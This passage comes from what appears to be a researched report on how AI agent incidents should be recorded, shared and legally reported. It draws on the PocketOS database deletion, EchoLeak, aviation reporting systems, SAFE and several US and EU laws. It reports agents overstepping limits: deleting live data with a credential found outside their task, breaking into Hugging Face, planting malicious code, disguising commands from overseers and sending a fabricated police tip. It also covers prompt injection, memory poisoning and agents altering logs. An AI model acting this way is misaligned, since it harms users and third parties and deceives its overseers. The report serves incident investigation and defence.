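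The experiment could even appear to confirm a false explanation. The composite suggests that the files were lost because the team had switched off approval, so the matched control would switch it back on, with a program simulating the person who approves actions. In ROGUE-AI, this simulated user approves only actions requested in the task, and none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions with the simulated user. The control for the composite would probably show no harm either, and readers would conclude that approval would have saved the files, although an engineer at the insurer had approved their deletion.

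A firm with an audit trail could avoid this by rebuilding each source incident separately before merging them. In the insurer's case, the simulated approver would sometimes have to miss a wrong target, as the engineer did. The firm could then publish the results with the composite but keep the builds private, since a faithful copy of a client's systems might identify the client.

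## What a report on an agent incident should record

The researchers who rebuilt reported incidents had to guess at unpublished prompts, settings and tool outputs. A writer who treats an incident as one request and one result can leave out most of what matters. The deletion of a live database at PocketOS, a start-up that makes booking software for car rental companies, is a good example.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS sent Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, a single request to delete a storage volume. The request included a valid access token, and Railway's system deleted the volume. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the system handled the request as it would have handled one from a routine script.

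A report on an agent incident should record the steps that led to the harmful action. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes such steps in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume it deleted held the live data. To explain the deletion, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read, which volume it was trying to delete and why nobody had to approve the command.

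Testing may not reveal such a sequence. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent combines tools, data and other agents while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development.

### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's error back to supervision and company practice. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three kinds:

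- System factors are built into the agent. They include its training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, an over-powerful tool or a web page containing a prompt injection.
- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent noticed information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out.

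System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for faults that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour, and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

The framework was tried on EchoLeak, the flaw that let a stranger's email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. The public record shows that Copilot's filters let the email through and that Copilot followed the hidden instructions. It doesn't show whether Copilot mistook those instructions for the user's or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. These errors, one of understanding and one of decision, may need different fixes. For example, marking outside text more clearly might correct the misunderstanding but not stop Copilot from following instructions it recognizes as malicious.

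To decide between such explanations, investigators need three kinds of record: activity logs, documentation of the system (with access to it where necessary), and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues match each record to the causes it can reveal. The user's prompt can reveal only contextual factors. To find a cognitive error, investigators need the model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, the timestamps and identifiers that put them in order, or enough access to run the system again. They therefore can't tell what kind of error the agent made from a report that gives only the request and the damage.

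Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the exact version of the model and system, list the tools and what they can do, and include logs with private material removed. They say developers should keep the complete logs for investigators, along with a history of changes to the system, details of how the agent gained access to each tool, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. That last record would help because a browser agent's logs may not show what someone agreed to in an earlier session.

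### What the 23 experts added

In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues published a longer list of fields, based on advice from 23 experts in universities and industry. They describe the earlier framework as one for non-security incidents, which is slightly unfair because its worked example, EchoLeak, is a security case. But their list does add records that matter when somebody may have attacked the agent.

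Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory. An attacker might plant an instruction there in one session for the agent to follow weeks later. The log of the later session would show the agent following what looked like its own note, and only the memory's history would let an investigator trace the instruction to the attacker. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that builds up gradually. They also ask for a record of where each piece of outside data came from and which version was used.

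The report should also record the chain of delegation, since a person may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second. It should trace the task back to whoever started it and state whose permissions the agent used for each tool call. Without this information, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent got around its access controls or carried out a bad order. The report should also describe the trust boundaries, which determine whose instructions each part of the system accepts.

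When several agents work together, the experts want the report to include the messages between them and the rules that coordinate them, because the combination can fail even when each agent works as its designers intended. In the Hugging Face attack, the log of a single run would have shown an agent reading a message board, but only the whole board showed how the agents had cooperated.

Several fields come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened. If an agent deleted data without a person's approval, a safeguard failed only if the design required that approval. Tools also need two fields, one for those the agent could access and one for those it used, because an agent may have access to twenty and use two. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

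The scheme is preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that investigators who use it reach better conclusions. Its table of fields has no row for the model's version, the harm or the recovery, so an organisation that adopted it would need to take those items from Ezell and colleagues or from a general incident form.

### PocketOS, field by field

The table below applies the experts' scheme to the PocketOS deletion, with the model's version added.

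| Field | What public accounts give | What is blank | What nobody can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and product | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool | Cursor's version and settings | Whether the current version would do the same |
| Messages and reasoning | The agent's explanation afterwards | The conversation and reasoning before the deletion | Whether the agent mistook live storage for test storage |
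| Memory and data sources | A token in an unrelated file | What else the agent read or had stored earlier | How it chose that volume |
| Autonomy, designed and actual | The agent deleted the volume without asking | Whether Cursor's settings required approval | Whether a safeguard failed or was missing |
| Tools, available and used | One deletion request to Railway | The other tools and calls | Whether the agent tried something safer first |
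| Identity | A token that opened a whole account | Who left it in the file, and when | Whether a routine check would have found it |
| Delegation | A routine task | Who set it, and in what words | Whether the request encouraged the agent to fix access problems itself |
| Links between agents | No mention of any | Whether Cursor used helper agents | Whether the error arose in a handover |

The missing reasoning text is easy to overlook because Crane published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. As at Replit, the agent generated this explanation when its user questioned it afterwards. The explanation may be right, but it can't replace the reasoning text from before the deletion.

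The confession is also weaker evidence of rule-breaking than Crane suggests. The agent cited rules against guessing and against destructive commands, and Crane concluded that it had admitted to violating every safety rule it was given. But the rule against destructive commands, as the agent quoted it, covers only git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, but he did not reproduce either in full.

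Secondary accounts have added details about the agent's autonomy without new evidence. IT Brew reports that Crane claimed the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. Crane's post actually attributes the blanket authority to the token and says that Railway's interface required no confirmation. He doesn't say what Cursor's approval settings were. A reader of IT Brew's version might conclude that PocketOS had told the agent it could delete things freely.

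Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that Railway's process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might still not have saved the database. Abdelwahab mentions limits on particular *actions* only for outside apps that a user authorises, so a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume.

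Whatever the missing fields contain, the agent could reach a token for the whole account, and Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately, although its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface, a fix that would work regardless of the agent's reasoning. Without the missing fields, outsiders cannot judge what Cursor or Anthropic should change. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

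### First reports and later corrections

Crane wrote his post a little over 30 hours after the deletion. He believed then that the newest usable backup was three months old, and his customers were dealing with drivers whose bookings had vanished. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere.

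The OECD entry preserves the first version, reporting that the agent deleted all backups and caused "significant data loss". It doesn't mention the recovery, although the AI Incident Database does.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report template that would make such corrections easier to follow. The initial report receives a number, and the reporter files follow-up and final reports under the same number. Anyone who had copied the initial PocketOS report could then find out that it was out of date.

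Reporting frameworks differ on how much an initial report should say about causes. The European Commission's template calls for a likely cause early on and the definitive one in the final report, while the OECD's framework calls for detailed causal categories from the start. Sidhu and colleagues ask the reporter to describe what the system did, without explaining it, and to list suspected factors separately, with "unknown" as an option. This separation would have helped at PocketOS, where the statement that the agent deleted the volume with a token for the whole account has held up, but Crane's claim that Railway's tokens could not be restricted is in dispute.

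A report should record dates with the same care. Crane's post places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. IT Brew puts the incident in May. Sidhu and colleagues ask reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would at least show which dates were inferred from news stories.

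The end date is harder to record because people may disagree about what it means. PocketOS's customers were working again, from the old backup, by the time Crane wrote. The recovery came two days later, and he expected sorting out the payment records to take weeks. The template defines the end as when the system returned to normal functioning, but people could still disagree about when that happened. Both the OECD's entry and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* report a 30-hour outage. That figure may be only the time between the deletion and Crane's post.

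If a field is compulsory, the person filling it in may guess. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These people may not have access to the logs, yet Sidhu and colleagues' template requires the model's name and version. Hugging Face could not have supplied either when it first reported its break-in, and its published guess about the model was wrong. The template allows "unknown" for dates and the amount of harm, and should allow it for the model too.

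It also makes describing an agent's autonomy and tools optional, although these details distinguish an agent incident from a chatbot's mistake. The required list of intended uses includes facial recognition and hiring but not software development, so PocketOS would have had to tick "other". A better rule for agents would require answers about autonomy, tools and identity but accept "unknown" or "not yet checked".

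When several systems contribute to an incident, the reporter must answer the template's questions for each one and name the main contributor. In the PocketOS incident, the reporter would have to decide too early whether the model, Cursor or Railway contributed most. Listing the systems in the order they acted would avoid this. Separate answers are also impractical for large groups of agents, such as those in the roughly 1,300 runs that METR and Redwood examined after the Hugging Face attack. Agents with the same configuration should share an entry, with a count and links to their logs.

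### Fixed categories and written accounts

Verizon codes its investigations with VERIS, a scheme that describes an incident by who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. Because every coder chooses from the same lists, an analyst can count thousands of incidents without reading an account of each. Pustozerova and colleagues favour such categories for standardised reports and would avoid narrative text, partly because a free description can easily reveal a name, a product or a trade secret.

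Categories can identify a company too. A form with six questions and five possible answers to each allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. If 1,000 reports were spread evenly at random among them, about 94 per cent would have a unique combination. Three questions would allow only 125 combinations, with an average of eight reports each. Real incidents cluster more than this, but an unusual one would still stand out. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want categories broad enough for each to contain a fair number of reports.

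Broad categories may hide differences that matter to engineers. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking triggered one, and in the other the software misidentified a stop sign. A simple classification scheme could give both accidents the same injury code and the same technical-cause code.

Agents make incidents harder to code in two ways. The agent at PocketOS used an employee's tool and the founder's token to do something nobody had requested, so a person coding the incident could reasonably name the user, the agent or its supplier as the actor. A set of codes also doesn't record the order of events. "Over-broad token, wrong target, deleted data" could describe an agent that went looking for a token or one whose user gave it the token.

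Coding each *step* instead of the whole incident would preserve the order of events. The report on PocketOS might list six steps: the agent hit an access error, searched files, found a token, sent a deletion request, received confirmation and reported to the user. Each step would have a time, an identity, a target and a result, all from fixed lists. The report should mark the last two steps as assumptions, since nobody has published the session.

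Someone still has to turn raw records into steps. A log may show that a user clicked on part of a web page, when the important fact is that the user pressed "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this difference the semantic gap. The translation can be wrong, so each coded step needs a link to the raw record. A short written account is still useful for anything the lists don't cover.

### Three layers

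One document can't hold every log, give an outside investigator enough to work with and be safe to publish, so the arrangement below uses three. None of the papers proposes it in this form, and nobody has tested it. It is an inference from the distinction Ezell and colleagues draw between information to report and information to retain, a similar distinction Pustozerova and colleagues draw between evidence and disclosure, and the linked reports of Sidhu and colleagues.

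The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, keeps the evidence. A confidential report contains the coded steps and the findings, and a public version contains what other people need in order to learn from the incident. For PocketOS, the contents might be:

| Subject | Evidence the operator keeps | Confidential report | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | All messages, reasoning, tool calls and replies | Coded steps, with edited extracts | A short account of the steps |
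| Memory and files | Versions before and after, with sources | What influenced the deletion | Whether the token came from an unrelated file |
| Token | Its identifier, permissions and history of use | Its scope, owner and intended purpose | "A token for the whole account" |
| Approval | Settings and their history | Designed and actual autonomy | Whether a person approved the deletion |
| Harm | Storage and recovery logs | Records lost and recovered, and for how long | Temporary loss, with a range for its size |
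| Dates | Exact times from each system's clock | Times, marked known or estimated | Month, and date of the last correction |

PocketOS could not assemble the first column alone, because Railway, Cursor and Anthropic may each hold part of it. Their clocks may differ slightly, which could reverse the apparent order of two steps that happened close together. Each entry in the confidential report should therefore state who supplied it. Where Crane and Railway disagree, the report can record both answers until somebody checks them.

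The operator has to save this evidence before anyone knows that it matters. Ezell and colleagues cite a policy under which Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years after a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage for risky uses such as agents that can spend money. In Manifold's ledger, though, half the incidents took 70 days or more to become public. Some of the companies probably noticed much sooner and could have saved their logs, but under a 30-day policy, the logs would often be gone by the time an outsider learned of the incident from its disclosure.

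Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among the fields to record. The operator should store a token's identifier and permissions instead of the token itself, since anyone who obtained a working token could use it. They also warn that an agent may alter its logs, so the operator should keep the logs where the agent can't write to them and in a form that reveals changes.

Publishing only totals doesn't remove every risk. If the recipient of the confidential reports publishes the number of incidents in a category only when there are at least five, a competitor could file four false reports in that category. If a number then appeared, the competitor would know that somebody else had filed a report. The recipient therefore has to check who is reporting.

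### When the public version is a composite

A company that can't safely publish even a disguised account of one incident might merge several. The label should then come in the title and again beside any summary of harm, because people copy those parts separately. For the invented composite about deleted test files, it could read:

> This account is a composite of three incidents and should not be counted as an incident itself. None of the three contained the whole sequence, and the failure and its apparent cause come from different companies. We left out the industries and the number of files. An independent reviewer has compared each detail with the original records.

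The third sentence is awkward enough that the publisher may prefer to take the failure and its cause from the same company after all.

The audit trail for a composite case study should link every detail to a numbered confidential report, the step in that report and the evidence the operator kept. It should also preserve the report's level of certainty about each detail. If the operator never had the agent's reasoning, the composite can't give the agent a motive, even a plausible one. It has to present any explanation the agent produced afterwards only as an after-the-fact explanation.

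The numbers also make it possible to correct composites. If an author had used PocketOS's three months of lost bookings in a story written that weekend, the detail would have been wrong by Monday. The publisher could use the numbers to find and correct every account that relied on the first report.

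## Confidential sharing schemes and legal duties to report

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways a company can pass on an account of an incident. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets certain criteria. Aviation has had both for decades, and most proposals for AI agents borrow from it.

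### How NASA collects reports from pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking for confidential reports of safety problems in 1975. Pilots had little reason to confess a mistake to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Pilots file most of them, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in aviation can also report events or hazards.

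A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter describes what happened in their own words and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
2. At least two analysts read the report. If a hazard can't wait, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or an aircraft manufacturer, though it can't order them to act.
3. The analysts look for other reports on the same event and combine them into one record.
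4. They may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip and keeps no copy of the name.
5. They remove the names of people and companies and blur other identifying details. A record gives the month and a six-hour period, for example, instead of the date and time.
6. NASA puts the reports it has analysed in full into a public database and prints extracts from some of them in a monthly newsletter.

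NASA merges reports only when they concern the same event, unlike a composite account, which combines different events. If a pilot and a controller both describe one near collision, the database shows their accounts side by side under one number, so readers can't count the event twice.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, section 91.25 of the US aviation regulations bars the FAA from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of a mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the person's first violation in five years. The person must also prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days, which they can do with the date-stamped strip that NASA returns. A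 pilot who suspects that a controller noticed an error therefore has a strong reason to report it quickly. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop a passenger from suing.

NASA warns that its counts of reports do not show how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, and some know more about the reporting system or have more to gain from using it than others. NASA also does not investigate the reports. At best, the number of reports on a subject gives the minimum number of events.

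### Compulsory reports in European aviation

European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and certain others to report listed kinds of event within 72 hours of learning of them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Anyone may report other events voluntarily. The regulation covers any event that endangered an aircraft or people, or could if left uncorrected, so the duty to report does not depend on harm.

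If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer sends the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. National databases hold no personal details. Employers may not punish staff for reporting. Subject to their criminal law, governments may not prosecute unintentional breaches that they know of only through a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Europeans call this approach "just culture". Pustozerova and colleagues take it to show that a duty to report is compatible with not punishing the person who reports.

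### MITRE's scheme and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Two years later, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

| | MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 15 organisations at launch | None yet. The alliance behind it has over 120 |
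| Who may report | Anyone, through a website | Members would have to report |
| What they share | Anonymised data on attacks and accidents | Confidential reports on incidents and some near misses, then public findings |
| Governance | A research centre run by MITRE | An independent body that no single vendor controls, with governments as observers |
| Evidence of use | No published results in the accounts cited here | None, since it is a draft |

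According to Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative*, MITRE considers an organisation for membership when it submits an incident, and members receive the protected data, so organisations have a reason to contribute beyond goodwill. The founding members included Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, CrowdStrike and Verizon Business. Pustozerova and colleagues still cited the scheme's website in 2026, but they class it as covering AI systems in general, without details specific to agents. Neither source gives the number of reports or an example of a member that changed its defences because of one.

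SAFE's draft is more demanding. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists events that members would have to report, including an AI system getting into a third party's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects something is wrong. Members would also have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so Anthropic's models would not have been exempt even though their instructions described an offline simulation.

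Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A confidential report to SAFE would follow within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. The 30-day and 90-day limits are close to those in European aviation.

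The draft came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises equal treatment of open and proprietary systems, and suggests that SAFE could publish tests and detection rules for other companies to run. These would be more useful than a newsletter because a company could use them to check its own agents directly.

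OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft in August, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, although their incidents had helped prompt it. In September, THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) called SAFE an active project, but Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a request for comments. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but it is much easier for a company to agree with a draft than to submit its first embarrassing report.

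### What carries over from aviation

SAFE's promoters describe the aviation model loosely. NASA's reporting system, ASRS, relies on what people choose to write, and its protections exclude accidents. Reading flight recorders is the job of accident investigators at a different agency, which has legal powers. Yet Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. The Linux Foundation describes NASA's system as designed to analyse and respond to flight accidents. SAFE would combine confidential reporting with investigation, and a company that would happily send it a page of text might hesitate to hand over complete logs.

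Competition is a smaller obstacle to sharing incident data than it looks. Airlines compete but pool safety data in a partnership that MITRE operates, which Dark Reading mentions as a precedent for the AI scheme. An airline loses little by helping a rival avoid a crash, since a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI companies have a similar interest in sharing information about flaws in tools they all use. They have less reason to share how they train or test a model, although several of the 2026 incidents began during training or testing.

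Legal liability is harder to deal with. Pilots have a reason to report to ASRS because the FAA, which would otherwise punish them, agreed to hold back. SAFE has no such agreement and, as Axios points out, offers no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose. Even if a regulator offered one, a company whose agent broke into someone's system would still face claims from the victim and from its own customers and shareholders.

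Legal advice may discourage companies from sharing what they learn from incidents. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, two staff of the law firm Epstein Becker Green recommend conducting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings can stay privileged, which means a court can't force the company to reveal them. A company could lose that privilege by sharing the findings with an exchange. It could still share the bare facts, which privilege doesn't normally cover, but other companies would learn less about why the agent acted as it did.

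The founders of AIUC, a company that works on insurance and standards for AI agents, suggest anonymous reporting in a commentary for SC Media. Reports would omit the company's name but describe what the agent did and which safeguards failed. Anonymity works well for common mistakes, such as an access key with too many permissions, but badly for developers of the most capable models, because there are so few of them. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, whereas a report about a leading developer's agents escaping from a hacking test could refer to perhaps half a dozen companies, most of which have already described their own incidents publicly.

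ASRS also takes reports from individuals. An engineer at an AI company may know about a near miss that the company would rather not report, but SAFE's duties apply to organisations. A reporting channel for employees would need to protect them from dismissal, which an industry exchange can't do without a supporting law.

Alerts should carry over most easily, because others can check and use an anonymous warning that a particular tool lets agents reach the internet. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that reports of near misses would be the most valuable part of SAFE, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. He adds that the usual procedure for software flaws doesn't fit, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it should not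 have had.

### The legal duties in December 2026

The laws on AI incidents mostly apply to developers and suppliers, and they mostly require severe harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | No general duty |
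| EU code of practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | No general duty |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Yearly anonymised summary by the state |
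| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | California's definition | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office |
| US guidance of 16 October | Control incident or near miss | None, as it is voluntary | Affected parties, NIST and the National Security Agency | Where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the chapter of the Act that sets the requirements for such systems. That chapter will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The same chapter contains the test for which systems are high-risk, so for now few if any providers clearly have to follow Article 73. Most coding agents would probably fall outside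 the article in any case.

The code of practice covers general-purpose models that could pose risks on a large scale. Companies sign it voluntarily, but it gives them a way to meet a binding duty in Article 55 of the Act to report serious incidents. It sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This limit is therefore the European rule most likely to cover an agent's break-in that hurt nobody. Signatories send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

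SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

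The last kind does not require harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The legislators use "catastrophic" to mean, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Members of the public may also report incidents to the state.

New York's legislators first set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, then replaced it with California's definition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company that must report in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, so California's 15-day deadline will matter less in practice.

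Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten practices for people who train and test highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance's title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't indicate how capable the agents are.

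The agencies advise operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach another target, and to give the affected parties' security teams timelines and transcripts. Operators should meet any legal duty to report and then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists informing the public, where appropriate, as the final practice. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care. If courts agree, a company that ignores them could be held liable even though they are voluntary.

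Older laws can still apply to agent incidents. For example, under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, the organisation responsible for personal data generally has 72 hours to inform the authorities of a leak, whether a person or an agent caused it.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The next table applies the definitions to five cases from earlier sections. It assumes that each rule is in force and covers the organisation involved, even though PocketOS and Replit do not train models of the size that California regulates.

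| Case | EU rules | California and New York | US guidance | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletes a live database | Unlikely | No | Arguable | Unclear |
| PocketOS loses its database for two days | Unlikely | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| EchoLeak | No | No | No | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| An AISI test agent tries to plant malicious code | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, as a near miss |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably, under the code | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes | Yes |

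Whether California's deception clause covers the OpenAI incident depends on its exact wording. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands while the company was testing their hacking ability. A lawyer could argue that the clause applies because the test was not designed to bring out deception, or that it does not apply because the disguises did not increase any catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether the European code of practice applies, because a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and the European rules concern models that companies put on the market.

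Pustozerova and colleagues note that the compromise of an agent does not trigger Article 73 unless it causes harm. EchoLeak could expose an organisation's confidential files, but the duty does not cover a flaw that researchers report before anyone exploits it. In the Agent Incident Registry, 255 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action involved no realised harm. Even a duty to report harm of any size would not cover those 255 records, and the actual laws require serious harm.

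The reportable events that Axios lists for SAFE concern third parties and confidential information, so a member whose agent destroyed its own user's data might not have to report the incident. Such failures, which involve no attacker, caused much of the real damage in the public record.

The US guidance covers agents that act without instruction, and the agencies treat actions resulting from prompt injection as instructed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* defends this distinction because different causes may need different investigations. That reasoning holds once the investigation is over, but on the first day an operator often can't tell whether the agent exceeded its limits on its own or followed an instruction hidden in a web page. A reporting rule that depends on the cause therefore requires an answer too early. SAFE avoids this problem by requiring a report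 whatever the cause.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance addresses only the organisations running the agents. By the author's count, about half of some 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The objection is partly unfair, since one of the guidance's ten practices is to notify victims and share evidence with them. But if a victim is never notified, the guidance doesn't help it work out that an agent was responsible.

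NIST may fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to revise its main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The Replit deletion would fall under the second. Such guidance is not binding, though, and the companies that follow it may be the ones that were already careful.

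### How reports can cause harm

An attacker could exploit a duty to report. Pustozerova and colleagues describe someone who attacks an important system only to make its operator file a legally required report, which may reveal trade secrets or confidential data. Keeping detailed evidence in-house and publishing little removes most of the reward, but the recipient of the confidential report then becomes an attractive target. An exchange that held prompts, permissions and records of credentials from a hundred companies would need better security than many of its members have.

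Attackers can also study the reporting form. If it covers only tool calls, they can design an attack that works through the agent's memory, so that every field still looks normal. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that secret data is easier to hide in larger reports. An insider or a compromised agent could use this technique, called steganography, to leak information.

Companies may also use agents to write or read reports, and incident evidence often contains text that an attacker wrote. An agent that summarises the log of a prompt injection will read the injected instructions and may follow them. The agent should therefore be given the log as untrusted input and be unable to send anything out.

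Some reports will be false. A company could invent an incident involving a competitor's product, and a hasty alert would spread the damage. Agents can make false reports too. According to the TechRadar piece, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. An anonymous form that anyone can fill in makes false reports easy, but checking every reporter's identity will deter some honest people. NASA's arrangement offers a way to avoid both problems, since it knows who the reporter is while it asks questions and then returns the name. To recognise someone who repeatedly files false reports, however, it would have to keep some record of them, which conflicts with its promise not to keep names.

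### Adding noise to the counts

Publishing only totals gives some protection, but a rare combination of categories can still identify a company, and a competitor can file false reports to learn whether a total includes a real one. A method called differential privacy limits both risks. The publisher adds a random number to each total so that no single report can change the chance of any published result by more than a fixed factor:

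> P(result with the report) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller value means more noise and more privacy.

A competitor might file four false reports to find out whether a fifth, genuine one exists. If the publisher sets ε to 1, the factor is about 2.7, so a competitor who initially thought the odds were even could become at most 73 per cent sure that the genuine report exists (e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73).

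The noise matters little when categories are large. With the standard form of noise and ε = 1, the published figure is off by one report on average and by more than three only about 5 per cent of the time. Readers who want to know whether a category holds 200 reports or 300 won't be misled by an error that small. If the category holds two reports, the noise can be larger than the number, which is another reason to keep categories broad.

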